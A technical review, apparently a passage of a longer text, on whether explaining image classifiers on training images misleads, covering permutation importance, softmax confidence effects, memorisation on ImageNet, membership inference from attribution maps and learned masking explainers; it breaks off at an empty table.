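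## Why explanations of training images can mislead: the arguments

A correctly labelled image with no duplicates can still be a poor test of an explanation method if someone has already used the image to fit the classifier, fit the explanation method or choose the method's settings.

Splitting the data can guard against all three at once. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), a study of models built from decision trees, uses separate parts of the data to train the models, select among them, compute explanations and measure prediction error. A researcher who downloads a trained ImageNet network could do something similar by tuning the explanation method on one half of the validation images and scoring it on the other.

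### What the researcher wants to know

How much using a training image can mislead a researcher depends on the question. The researcher may want to know what the classifier does on that particular image, how well an explanation method will work on images encountered in practice, or which features help classify new images correctly.

| | What the classifier does on this image | How well the method works on new images | Which features generalise |
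|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier fitted on the image | No harm | Harm if the classifier behaves differently on new images | Serious harm |
| Explainer fitted on the image | Little harm if a separate test confirms the map | Serious harm | Some harm, since its maps may be wrong elsewhere |
| Settings chosen on the image | Little harm | Harm that grows with the number of settings tried | Little harm |

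The first column is mostly harmless because the classifier is the thing under study, however it was trained. If a network recognises one training photograph by a watermark in the corner, a map that marks the watermark is correct. But that map would not show that the network relies on watermarks in general, or that the same method would find the evidence equally well in a photograph the network was not trained on.

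Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, analysed what happens when the explainer itself has learned from the images. They considered explanations that replace a complicated model $f$ with a simple formula near one point. Let $g_{x'}$ be the formula made for the point $x'$. Their error measure takes a point $x$ from the data distribution $D$, picks a nearby $x'$ from a neighbourhood $N_x$, and checks how well the formula for $x'$ predicts the model's output at $x$:

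$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\; \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim N_x}\left[ (f(x) - g_{x'}(x))^2 \right].$$

LIME can avoid overfitting by creating as many altered copies of an input as it needs and running the model on them. RISE can likewise draw new masks. Other methods fit all their formulas to one fixed sample of real cases, and those formulas can fit the sample better than they fit new cases. Li and colleagues proved that the error on new cases is at most the error on the sample plus a penalty. The penalty shrinks as the neighbourhoods overlap more, because each formula is then fitted to more cases.

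They also measured the gap on several small regression datasets, using data the model had not been trained on. They fitted the explanations on one half of this data and tested them on the other. The error was higher on the test half, and in most of their plots the gap narrowed as the neighbourhoods widened. So an explainer can overfit even when the classifier has never been trained on the images. Li and colleagues warn that their bound becomes useless for data such as images, where realistic neighbourhoods hardly overlap. The bound supports the general worry about learned explainers but cannot be used to estimate how large the problem is on ImageNet.

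### Permutation importance and the case for held-out data

The debate over training and test data is most developed for *permutation feature importance*, a method used mainly on tables of data. A researcher measures the model's error, shuffles the values of one feature among the cases, and measures the error again. Shuffling keeps the feature's values realistic but breaks their link with the outcome. With $e_{\text{orig}}$ for the original error and $e_{\text{perm},j}$ for the error after shuffling feature $j$, the importance is

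$$FI_j = \frac{e_{\text{perm},j}}{e_{\text{orig}}} .$$

A value of 1 means that shuffling made no difference. Some researchers use the difference between the two errors instead, which makes the neutral value 0.

Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Feature Importance* tests the method on data in which no feature is related to the outcome. He generated 200 cases, each with 50 random features and a random outcome, and fitted a support vector machine, a standard model flexible enough to fit noise. Its mean absolute error was 0.29 on the training cases and 0.82 on new ones. Always guessing zero would have given 0.78 on the new cases, so the model had learned nothing useful. Many features still looked important on the training data, but their importances were close to 1 on new data. The top feature on the training data, X42, scored 1.21 there and 1.04 on new data.

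The argument for held-out data is that permutation importance compares errors, and the error on training data is too low, so importances computed from it are unreliable. A reader of the training results would believe that X42 helps predict the outcome, which is false by construction.

However, part of the contrast comes from dividing by the original error. On the training data, an importance of 1.21 on an error of 0.29 means the error rose by about 0.06. On the test data, an importance of 1.04 on an error of 0.82 means it rose by about 0.03. The excess over 1 is about five times as large on the training data, but the increase in error is only about twice as large. X42 also had the highest of 50 noisy importance values on the training data, so it would look special there even if all the features mattered equally to the model.

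Overfitting may inflate feature importances without changing their order. In *PFI*, Dankers generated data with four useful features and fitted gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees. With a well-tuned model, the importances ranged from 1 to 2.4 on test data and from 1.1 to 4 on training data. When he made the model overfit, the training range became much wider and the test range hardly changed. The four features kept the same order each time. Many tests of image explanations, including deletion, use only the order of the pixels, so this result is mildly reassuring for them. But Dankers's features all had real effects of clearly different sizes, which made their order easy to preserve.

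### The case for training data

Molnar also argues for using training data. He plotted how the support vector machine's output changes with X42 and found that the model does depend on it. The importance of 1.04 on new data does not reflect this dependence, because a feature that moves the predictions at random makes bad predictions no worse on average. The training result of 1.21 is therefore a better guide to what the model uses. He also notes that the best final model is usually trained on all the data, which leaves none for computing importances. He wrote of the choice between training and new data, "I do not have a definite answer".

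The disagreement is largely about what permutation importance should measure. Training data can show which features the model relies on, while new data show which features help it predict correctly. A later version of the chapter, *Permutation Feature Importance*, recommends computing permutation importance on unseen data and using other methods to find out which features the model uses.

One of those methods is SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features by averaging how much each one changes it as features are added in different orders. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, fitted a gradient-boosting model to 20 random features and an unrelated outcome. SHAP showed which features the model used, while permutation importance on test data showed all 20 to be irrelevant. Both results are correct,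 because the model uses features that do not improve its predictions on test data, and seeing this requires both methods.

The practical argument about running out of data is weak for ILSVRC 2012, which has 150,000 images outside the training split. The choice is harder for someone who trains a final medical classifier on every available scan, because holding out scans for explanations would mean training and explaining a different model.

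### Methods that do not measure error

Most image explanations do not use the true label. Grad-CAM, RISE, integrated gradients and the deletion test all use the classifier's output for a chosen class. The argument that training error is too low therefore does not apply to them directly. *Model Interpretation* (Dandl, Biecek and colleagues) says that methods based on performance need test data, but that differences between training and test data are less pronounced for methods based on predictions, such as SHAP.

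Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, tested this for two such methods. The simpler one, *partial dependence*, sets one feature to the same value $v$ in every case and averages the model's predictions:

$$\widehat{PD}(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat f\big(v, x^{(i)}_{\text{rest}}\big),$$

where $x^{(i)}_{\text{rest}}$ stands for the other features of case $i$. On held-out data this average is an unbiased estimate of the model's true average response. On training data the proof fails, because the model $\hat f$ depends on the same cases that go into the average.

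In simulations with known true effects, this possible bias was negligible, even for models the researchers had deliberately overfitted. Sample size mattered more, because holding out a fifth of the data left fewer cases for the estimate and made it noisier. Heiß and colleagues conclude that training data are safe and often preferable for these methods, although they tested only two kinds of model on data with few features.

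One likely reason for the small bias is that partial dependence mostly tests the model on cases it was not trained on, since setting a feature to $v$ turns a training case into a new combination of values. RISE and the deletion test similarly run the classifier on masked versions of a photograph. A plain gradient depends on the network's behaviour at the exact photograph, where any effect of memorisation should be strongest. Applying this reasoning to image classifiers is only conjecture, because they have far more parameters than the models in the simulations and may recognise a lightly masked training photograph.

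There is also evidence that SHAP can mislead on training data. *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020) applied it to a random forest, a set of decision trees each trained on a random sample of the cases, that predicted who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. SHAP gave importance to the passenger's ID number, which should have no predictive value. The paper traces this to mixing the cases a tree was trained on with those left out of its sample. The ID number's contribution disappeared when SHAP values were computed on the left-out cases and multiplied by the true outcome before averaging.

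Multiplying by the outcome, however, changes what is measured, because it rewards a feature for pushing predictions in the right direction, as permutation importance does. The trees had used the ID number, so the original SHAP values were a fair description of the model, though a poor guide to survival. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) describes a related correction that shrinks SHAP values from training data where they disagree with values from other data. It also proposes one that needs no held-out data and instead penalises features whose importance is unstable. Both corrections are useful for finding informative features, but someone who wants to know what the model does needs neither, and both could hide a feature on which the model wrongly relies.

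*OTCliM* (2024), a study that predicts turbulence in the atmosphere, computes SHAP values on training data because the model's predictions there are closer to the true values. But a model can fit its training data closely by overfitting, so the close fit does not make the SHAP values a better guide to the atmosphere.

### How confidence changes the numbers

A classifier is usually more confident about images it learned from, and confidence alone can change an explanation's numbers. A network first computes an unbounded score for each class, called a *logit*. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that sum to one:

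$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \frac{\partial p_c}{\partial z_c} = p_c(1-p_c).$$

The derivative on the right measures how quickly the probability changes with its own logit. It is $0.70 \times 0.30 = 0.21$ at $p = 0.70$ and $0.9999 \times 0.0001$, or about 0.0001, at $p = 0.9999$. The derivative is therefore about 2,100 times larger for the less confident prediction, even if both images affect the logits in the same way.

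The same factor appears in the gradient for a pixel $x$:

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c(1-p_c)\left[\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \sum_{j \neq c} \frac{p_j}{1-p_c}\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x}\right].$$

The bracket compares the pixel's effect on the chosen class with its average effect on the others. The factor in front is the same for every pixel, so it dims or brightens the whole map without changing which pixels stand out. Dividing the map by its highest value removes the factor. Taking the gradient of the logit instead of the probability avoids it, but the map then no longer subtracts the evidence for other classes. The factor matters when a researcher averages unscaled maps over many images or compares their absolute size. One image with a probability of 0.70 can then count as much as 2,100 images with a probability of 0.9999.

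Integrated gradients is much less sensitive to this. Its pixel scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the real image and the starting image. If the output for the starting image is a probability near zero, the scores add up to about 0.70 in one case and 0.9999 in the other, a ratio of only 1.4.

Confidence also affects the deletion test, as the overlapping "laptop" and "notebook" classes showed. Suppose that removing the pixels of two images in four steps leaves the same shares of the original probability each time: 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The area under this relative curve is 0.325. If one image starts at 0.99 and the other at 0.70, the deletion scores are

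$$0.99 \times 0.325 \approx 0.322 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.70 \times 0.325 \approx 0.228 .$$

The scores have the same ratio as the starting probabilities, about 1.41, although the maps are equally good by this measure. The scores differ by 0.094, nearly three times the gap between the best and worst methods in Petsiuk and colleagues' deletion results. Greater confidence therefore makes a method look worse on deletion and better on insertion.

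When two methods explain the same image, the starting probability scales both scores equally, so it cannot change which is better. But it can change which method has the better average over several images. In another invented example, one method has relative areas of 0.30 on the confident image and 0.20 on the other, and a second method has 0.25 and 0.26. The first method has the lower, and so better, average, 0.250 against 0.255. Multiplying the areas by the starting probabilities of 0.99 and 0.70 changes the averages to about 0.219 and 0.215, which makes the second method better.

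Dividing each curve by its starting value corrects this but may not remove the whole effect of confidence. Suppose that hiding a dog's head lowers the log-odds of "dog", $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 2 in both images. A probability of 0.9999 then falls only to 0.9993, while a probability of 0.70 falls to 0.24. The curve that starts at 0.9999 stays high for longer, so its relative area is also larger. A difference in deletion scores between training and validation images can therefore count as a difference in map quality only if the model is similarly confident on both sets of images or the test is based on log-odds.

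### Faithfulness depends on the images

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, build the choice of test cases into the definition of faithfulness. Their first measure, *consistency*, is the probability that two cases with the same explanation also get the same prediction. Let $e(x)$ be the explanation for case $x$, $f(x)$ the prediction, and $\mu$ the distribution of cases. The consistency at $x$ is

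$$m^c(x) = \Pr_{x' \sim \mu}\big( f(x') = f(x) \,\mid\, e(x') = e(x) \big).$$

Their second measure, *sufficiency*, also counts cases that the explanation applies to but that received a different explanation. Suppose a program labels a landscape "savannah" and gives the explanation "contains a zebra". Sufficiency then depends on every picture with a zebra, including one whose label the program explained by a baobab tree. Averaging either measure over $\mu$ gives a score for the whole explanation method.

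These scores can change depending on the collection of images, even when the classifier and the explanation method stay the same. If 96 of 100 pictures with the zebra explanation get the label "savannah", the consistency for those 96 is about 0.96. In a collection with many zoo photographs, it might be 0.60. Dasgupta and colleagues make the same point about an animal recogniser whose explanations ignore marsupials. This omission might do little harm in North America, but it would be harmful in Australia.

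They tested this on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They divided the test records into two populations with different proportions of high and low earners and compared four explanation methods on each. Anchors, which explains a prediction with a simple rule, had the highest consistency in one population (0.934), and SHAP had the highest in the other (0.885). The model had not been trained on any of these records, so the best method depended only on the mix of cases.

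A score on ImageNet validation images therefore applies only to similar photographs, and someone who plans to explain classifications of medical scans or security footage needs a new test. A score on training images has a further problem because the classifier has adapted to those images individually. They may come from nearly the right distribution, but they are no longer an independent sample of how the classifier behaves. Heiß and colleagues found the same gap in the proof for partial dependence.

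Consistency would be difficult to measure for attribution maps. The estimate that Dasgupta and colleagues propose gives a score of zero to any case whose explanation is unique. SHAP is perfectly consistent in theory, because its values add up to the prediction minus a constant, but its estimated consistency on the Adult data was only 0.02 because almost every set of values was unique. Grouping similar values raised the estimate to as much as 0.95, depending on the grouping method. An attribution map with scores for thousands of pixels will hardly ever recur exactly, so a researcher would first have to simplify it, perhaps to the name of the object it marks. The result would then depend on the simplification as well as on the images.

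### When training images are the right choice

Some questions are about the training images themselves. For example, a developer might find a domestic ferret on a sofa labelled "black-footed ferret" in the training set and want to know what the classifier learned from it. A map of that photograph can show whether the network now bases the wrong label on the animal or the sofa. No held-out photograph can replace it, although similar ones would help show whether the network also relies on sofas in other images.

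The map alone does not prove that this photograph affected what the network learned. Many other training images of domestic ferrets have the same wrong label, and the map might look the same if the developers had left this one out. Isolating the photograph's effect requires comparing networks trained with and without it, as membership experiments do.

Training images are also the right choice for finding shortcuts in the data, such as a watermark that appears mostly in one class. A developer can explain the network's predictions on that class's training images, look for maps that highlight the watermark, and then add the watermark to held-out photographs of other classes. If the predictions change, the shortcut also affects new images. If they don't, the network may use the watermark only together with other details of its training photographs.

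## Measured differences between explanations of seen and unseen images

Researchers have used ImageNet to measure how training on an image changes a network's predictions, but they have mostly used smaller datasets to measure how it changes explanations of those predictions.

### How much ImageNet networks memorise

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured how often a network labels a training image correctly only because that image was in its training set. Let $A$ be the training procedure, $S$ the training set, and $S^{\setminus i}$ the same set without image $x_i$ and its label $y_i$. The *memorisation value* of the image is

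$$\text{mem}(A, S, i) = \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S)}[h(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i) = y_i],$$

where $h$ is the trained network. The formula uses probabilities because training involves chance, for example in the random starting weights. A typical photograph of a bobsled has a value near 0, since a network can recognise it from the other bobsleds. A photograph of something else labelled "bobsled" may have a value near 1, because nothing in the other images would lead a network to that label.

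Applying the definition directly would mean retraining the network many times without each image in turn. For ILSVRC 2012, estimates with a standard deviation of 0.1 would take on the order of 100 million training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 ResNet-50 networks, each on a random 70% of the images, so about 1,400 networks trained on any given image and about 600 did not. If 95% of the networks trained on an image and 30% of the others label it correctly, its estimated value is the difference, 0.65.

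The estimates for all images use the same 2,000 networks, and the standard error for a single image is at most about 0.024. But the estimates apply to networks trained on 70% of the data. An unusual image is less likely to have a similar image in a smaller training set, so the values for the full set are probably a little lower.

About 32% of the training images, or roughly 410,000, had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. Removing them and retraining lowered accuracy on the validation images by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. Feldman and Zhang conclude that memorisation helps with rare kinds of picture. They found 1,641 pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a validation image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. These pairs included 1,462 different validation images, of which 1,298 appeared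 in only one pair. The pairs with the largest effects were almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken together, but in most pairs the two images only looked alike.

Memorisation is therefore common but uneven. The images with high memorisation values are atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled, while the network would have recognised many of the others without training on them. An average explanation score over a sample of training images combines both groups.

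The common practice of explaining only correctly classified images makes training and validation images harder to compare. The network often classifies an atypical training image correctly because it has memorised the label, but misclassifies an equally atypical validation image, which is then excluded. The remaining validation images are therefore easier, on average, than the remaining training images, and this alone could produce a difference in their explanation scores.

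Feldman and Zhang also ran an experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small photographs in 100 classes. They trained one ResNet-50 on all the training images, froze every layer except the last, and trained thousands of new last layers on random subsets. Only 38 training images then had a memorisation value above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. The frozen layers had been trained on every image and already placed the memorised ones close to others of their class. Leaving an image out of the last layer's training therefore doesn't make it unseen. This may not hold for self-supervised networks, whose lower layers learn without labels.

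Memorisation values depend only on whether the network labels an image correctly. A network might label an image correctly whether or not it was trained on that image, yet use different evidence in each case. Detecting this difference requires comparing the explanations.

### Attribution maps of members and non-members

Much of the evidence on whether explanations of seen and unseen images differ comes from privacy research. In *membership inference*, someone tries to tell from a model's output whether a particular record was in its training data. This can reveal private information if, for example, all the training records belong to patients with one disease. Records in the training data are called *members*, and all others are *non-members*. If attribution maps help to tell the two apart, maps of seen and unseen images must differ in some way. Researchers usually assign records to the two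 groups at random, which avoids the differences in content between ImageNet's training and validation photographs.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, reduced each map to one number. For a map with scores $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n$ and mean $\bar\phi$, they calculated

$$\text{Var}(\phi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\phi_i - \bar\phi)^2$$

and expected it to be smaller for members. Training pushes the boundary between classes away from the training examples, so a small change to a member should hardly affect the output, and its gradients should be small. The softmax calculation predicts the same for any confident answer. The sum of the absolute scores worked equally well, so the signal is mainly the overall size of the scores.

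They tested gradient maps on six datasets, none of them ImageNet. CIFAR-10 is the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100.

| Dataset | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Did gradient variance reveal members? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping histories) | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas (hospital stays) | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 | 97% | 29% | No |
| CIFAR-10 | 93% | 53% | No |
| Hospital (diabetic patients) | 64% | 61% | No |
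| Adult (census records) | 85% | 85% | No |

On Adult and Hospital, the models had hardly overfitted, so there was little to detect. The CIFAR-100 network had the largest gap between training and test accuracy, 68 points, yet gradient variance did not reveal which images it had been trained on. Shokri and colleagues explain that the variance differs widely between images, which would hide any effect of training. A second network given the whole gradient map, instead of one number, still performed very poorly on CIFAR-10.

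Integrated gradients and other methods that pass a signal back through the network gave results similar to those of plain gradients on Purchase, Texas and CIFAR-10. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an input, did no better than guessing. LIME also did no better than guessing, but the evidence for this is weak. Because LIME is slow, the researchers tested it on models trained on only 1,000 records from Purchase or Texas. Gradient variance also failed on Purchase at that size, so only the Texas result shows a difference between it and LIME.

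Shokri and colleagues suggest that the lack of a signal may be a flaw in SmoothGrad and LIME, because an explanation of a model that has memorised its labels should reflect that memorisation. This seems too strong, because both methods describe the model's behaviour in a region around the input, and the effect of memorisation may fade within that region. A single number can also fail to show a change in which features score highest.

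They also varied the number of features from 1 to 10,000, using artificial data. Up to about 100 features, the size of the gradients had almost no correlation with whether a point was in the training data. A correlation appeared between roughly 1,000 and 10,000 features and weakened once the network could no longer fit its training data. With few features, the data points lie close together, and new points are near a class boundary as often as training points are. With more features, the network overfits, and the training points and new points separate.

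With artificial data, the range of input sizes that showed a correlation depended on the size of the network. A standard ImageNet input has 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 values, far more than in the experiment. CIFAR images, with 3,072 values, fall within that range, but they showed no correlation. The number of input values is therefore a poor guide to what would happen on ImageNet.

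### Comparing each image with itself

Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data*, reduced the effect of variation between images. For each image, they estimated how large its attribution map usually is when a network has trained on it and when it has not, then calculated which case better fitted the map from the network under test. With this comparison, an image that always produces large gradients is not classed as unseen for that reason alone.

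Their networks were vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. The researchers took networks pre-trained on ImageNet and trained them further on five other datasets. The images counted as members came from this further training, so the researchers did not compare seen and unseen ILSVRC 2012 images.

The table gives the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen member looks more like a member than a randomly chosen non-member does. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level. The signal is the sum of a map's absolute scores. SVHN contains house numbers, and GTSRB contains German traffic signs.

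| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Food 101 | SVHN | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gradient | 0.639 | 0.716 | 0.782 | 0.605 | 0.518 |
| Gradient times input | 0.639 | 0.716 | 0.780 | 0.603 | 0.518 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.590 | not tested | 0.700 | 0.554 | 0.508 |
| Gradient-based SHAP | 0.554 | 0.586 | 0.616 | 0.532 | 0.502 |

Seen and unseen photographs can produce measurably different maps, though the two groups overlap heavily and are almost indistinguishable on the traffic signs. The Food 101 figures need caution because the AUC for gradient times input was only 0.517 when the researchers used the variance of the maps instead of the sum. The two measures usually rise and fall together, so such a large disagreement is hard to explain.

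The difference was much clearer for some images than for others. On CIFAR-10, a threshold that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of unseen images identified 9.3% of training images from their absolute gradients. This fits the finding that networks memorise some images far more than others, although Huang and colleagues did not compare their results with memorisation values.

They also retrained the networks with *differential privacy*, which limits how much any one image can change the weights and adds random noise during training. Most of the results then fell close to chance, which is good evidence that the original differences came from the networks learning individual images.

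### A stronger signal with a weaker control

*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger differences in a study of 15 explanation methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB. The study trained a detector on the maps alone and measured the share of the model's training images that the detector identified while wrongly flagging 0.1% of unseen images. For integrated gradients on GTSRB, it identified 43.52%, compared with the 0.1% expected from guessing.

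These figures depend heavily on how the researchers trained the detector. It did little better than chance when its training examples of members and non-members came from the same kind of data, and much better when the non-members came from a different kind. The table shows both versions for CIFAR-10. VarGrad measures how much a map varies when noise is added to the image, and Grad-CAM++ is a refinement of Grad-CAM.

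| Method | Same kind of data | Different kind of data |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.07% | 10.38% |
| VarGrad | 0.10% | 6.78% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.52% | 4.88% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.11% | 0.95% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.52% | 6.70% |
| SHAP | 0.41% | 5.04% |
| LIME | 0.37% | 10.26% |

Ben Hmida and colleagues argue that the second version is more realistic, because an attacker may face training and test data from different sources. But the first version is the better control for measuring the effect of having seen an image, because in the second a detector can learn to tell the two kinds of picture apart. The main figures are the best of 20 runs with different random seeds, so they overstate a typical result.

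The methods also rank differently in the two columns. SmoothGrad has the lowest figure in the first and the highest in the second. Neither column gives a reliable ranking of how much each method's maps change when a network has seen the image.

The same paper's results for Shokri and colleagues' variance signal conflict with what Shokri and colleagues found. For the seven methods in the table, the signal's accuracy was 59% to 62% on CIFAR-10 and 71% to 78% on CIFAR-100, with members and non-members counting equally. Shokri and colleagues had found no useful signal in gradient maps of these images, and none in SmoothGrad or LIME on any data they tried. Different networks and training may explain the conflict. The seven methods work in very different ways but give similar accuracy, which suggests a common cause such as the network's confidence.

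### Whether the map adds anything to the prediction

If confidence is the cause, the prediction alone may reveal membership just as well as the map. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 25 studies of privacy attacks that use explanations, nine of them on membership, propose measuring the difference

$$\Delta = M(\text{prediction and explanation}) - M(\text{prediction alone}),$$

where $M$ is the success of the test and everything else stays the same. They note that many studies change more than the explanation between the two conditions, so the part due to the explanation remains unclear. They also conclude that no family of explanations is uniformly unsafe.

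Shokri and colleagues tested combinations and found that adding the map to the model's *loss*, a measure of its error on the true label, gave no improvement, so $\Delta$ was about zero in that case. Huang and colleagues found that the size of the map did better than the loss on CIFAR-10, with an AUC of 0.639 against 0.570, but they tested the two separately and did not measure what the map adds to the loss. Oksuz and colleagues would require that measurement before attributing the gain to the explanation.

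Rescaling explanation maps removes the effect of the model's confidence on the size of their values, but it does not remove a change in which parts of the image they mark.

### Why a detectable difference may not affect a test

A difference between explanations can reveal that an image was in the training set without making the explanation worse. Suppose a map scores four regions of an image 8, 4, 2 and 1 for a network that has not seen the image, and 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 for a network that has trained on it. The variance of the second set of scores is 100 times smaller, so a detector could easily separate the two. But the regions rank in the same order, so the pointing game gives the same result and the deletion test removes the regions in the same sequence. The deletion scores may still differ because the networks differ in confidence.

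An explanation can also change while the variance of its scores stays the same. The scores 8, 4, 2, 1 and the scores 1, 2, 4, 8 have the same variance but opposite orders, so a test based on variance would find no difference between them. The failure to detect members of CIFAR-10 from gradient variance therefore does not show that training left the maps unchanged.

Shokri and colleagues observe that a map of random numbers reveals nothing about membership, but such a map is useless as an explanation. Neither a stronger nor a weaker membership signal therefore indicates a better explanation. The strength of the signal also doesn't show whether testing on training images would change how methods rank, since every method might gain or lose by the same amount.

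DeepLeak's experiments with protective measures have a similar limit. Ben Hmida and colleagues clipped extreme scores, set weak ones to zero and added noise, which removed most of the signal that distinguished seen from unseen images. They judged the usefulness of the altered maps by how little the maps changed when the image changed slightly. A stable map can still be unfaithful to the network, so this test does not show that the altered maps describe it as well as the originals do.

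### Networks trained on different parts of the data

Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, compared the maps directly. They divide a dataset into $k$ equal parts, called folds, and train $k$ networks, each on all the folds but one. For an image $x$ in fold $i$, network $i$ has never seen it and every other network has. If $\phi_x^{(i)}$ is the map from network $i$ and $d$ is a measure of distance between maps, the comparison is

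$$\delta_x^{(i,j)} = d\big(\phi_x^{(i)}, \phi_x^{(j)}\big), \qquad x \in \mathcal{V}_i,\; i \neq j,$$

where $\mathcal{V}_i$ is the fold that network $i$ did not use. Both maps explain the same photograph, so differences in subject, position or background cannot affect the result.

Fel and colleagues average these distances over the cases where both networks give the right answer and turn the average into a score they call mean generalisability, or MeGe:

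$$\text{MeGe} = \frac{1}{1 + \text{average distance}} .$$

Identical maps score 1, and maps with an average distance of 0.25 score 0.8. A second score, relative consistency (ReCo), also uses the cases where only one network is right. It measures how well a single distance threshold separates those cases from the ones where both networks are right. The reasoning is that two networks should not give the same explanation for contradictory answers.

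The experiments covered several networks, common explanation methods and image datasets, including ImageNet. High scores on the usual faithfulness tests did not guarantee high scores on the new ones. *1-Lipschitz* networks, whose output can never change by more than the input, had higher MeGe and ReCo than ordinary networks of similar accuracy. The stability of a map therefore depends on both the network and the explanation method, and a low MeGe may only mean that the networks use different evidence.

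MeGe also leaves out most of the strongly memorised images. Networks classify an image with a memorisation value near 1 correctly when they have trained on it and incorrectly when they have not. Such an image rarely enters the MeGe average, which only includes cases where both networks are right. It enters ReCo instead, where a large distance between the maps improves the method's score. MeGe therefore mainly measures how maps change for images that the network could recognise without having trained on them.

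MeGe also does not separate the effect of seeing the image from other differences between the networks. Suppose there are five folds and the image is in the first. Networks 1 and 2 share three training folds, as do networks 2 and 3, but of these three networks only network 1 has not seen the image. If the maps from networks 1 and 2 differ more, on average over many images, than those from networks 2 and 3, the excess measures the effect of having seen the image. Researchers could calculate this from the networks they already train for MeGe.

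### Networks trained on random labels

A network trained on labels that have nothing to do with the pictures is an extreme case of memorisation. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they reproduced most of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. The researchers compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a method gives similar maps for both, its maps do not depend on the relation the network learned between pictures and labels.

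This test used small networks and two simple datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing). ImageNet appeared only in a companion test, which replaced the weights of a trained network with random ones, layer by layer. Across the tests, plain gradients and Grad-CAM responded to the changes. Guided backpropagation, which passes back only positive signals, was much less sensitive, and its maps resembled the output of an edge detector.

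The shuffled-label test can reject methods whose maps do not depend on what the network learned, but it does not measure how training on an image changes that image's explanation. It compares maps for test images, whose labels the network had not memorised. The network trained on true labels and the one trained on shuffled labels also learned different tasks, whereas an ordinary ImageNet network learns real patterns and also memorises some unusual examples. A method could pass the test and still give nearly identical maps for seen and unseen photographs, or fail it because it mostly traces edges in any picture.

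### The missing comparison on ILSVRC 2012

No study seems to have scored the same attribution methods on both training and validation images from ILSVRC 2012, though one may exist. The membership experiments by Shokri, Huang, Ben Hmida and their colleagues used other datasets. Fel and colleagues included ImageNet but compared maps between networks, which does not show whether a method scores better on deletion or localisation for images the network was trained on.

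To check whether explanation methods rank in the same order on seen and unseen images, researchers could divide the training images randomly into halves and train one network on each. Every image would then be seen by one network and unseen by the other, and averaging over both halves would cancel any general difference between the networks. Scoring the two original splits instead would be a weak test, because their photographs differ in age and content and some appear in both.

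Such an experiment would need only two training runs, though several pairs of networks would show how much the result depends on chance. Each network would train on half the usual data and would probably memorise more than a standard one, so any effect might be larger than in published comparisons. Researchers could use Feldman and Zhang's public memorisation values for ImageNet to check whether the effect is concentrated in the images that networks memorise most.

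## Explanation methods fitted or tuned on ImageNet

An explanation method can itself depend on ImageNet, either because it was trained on ImageNet or because researchers used ImageNet images to choose its settings, such as a threshold or an amount of blur.

### How a masking network learns

Masking networks, a common kind of learned explainer, take a photograph and return a mask, a grid of values between 0 and 1 in which 1 means "keep this pixel". The mask serves as the attribution map. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, trained a network to produce the mask in a single pass because searching for a mask separately for each photograph usually takes more than 100 steps and tends to overfit that photograph.

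They wanted the mask to meet two conditions. The classifier should recognise the class from the kept region alone, and it should no longer recognise the class once that region is gone. In each training step, the masking network proposes a mask $M$ for an image $X$ and a class $c$. The software makes one picture that keeps only the marked region and another that removes it, and runs the classifier on both. The classifier's weights stay fixed, while the masking network's weights change slightly to reduce the loss

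$$L(M) = \lambda_1 TV(M) + \lambda_2 AV(M) - \log f_c\big(\Phi(X, M)\big) + \lambda_3 f_c\big(\Phi(X, 1-M)\big)^{\lambda_4}.$$

Here $f_c$ is the classifier's probability for the class, and $\Phi(X, M)$ is the picture with everything outside the mask replaced. The third term is large if the classifier fails to recognise the class in the kept region, and the last is large if it still recognises the class in the remainder. $AV$ is the average mask value, which keeps the mask small. $TV$ adds up the squared differences between neighbouring mask values, which keeps the mask smooth. Without this smoothing, a faint speckled mask can change the classifier's output without covering anything relevant. Dabkowski and Gal also switch the fill at random between strong blur and a noisy plain colour, so that the network cannot adapt to either one.

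Suppose a dog fills 30% of a photograph. The table compares four masks, using invented probabilities and leaving out smoothness.

| Region kept | Share of picture | Probability from the region alone | Probability without the region | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
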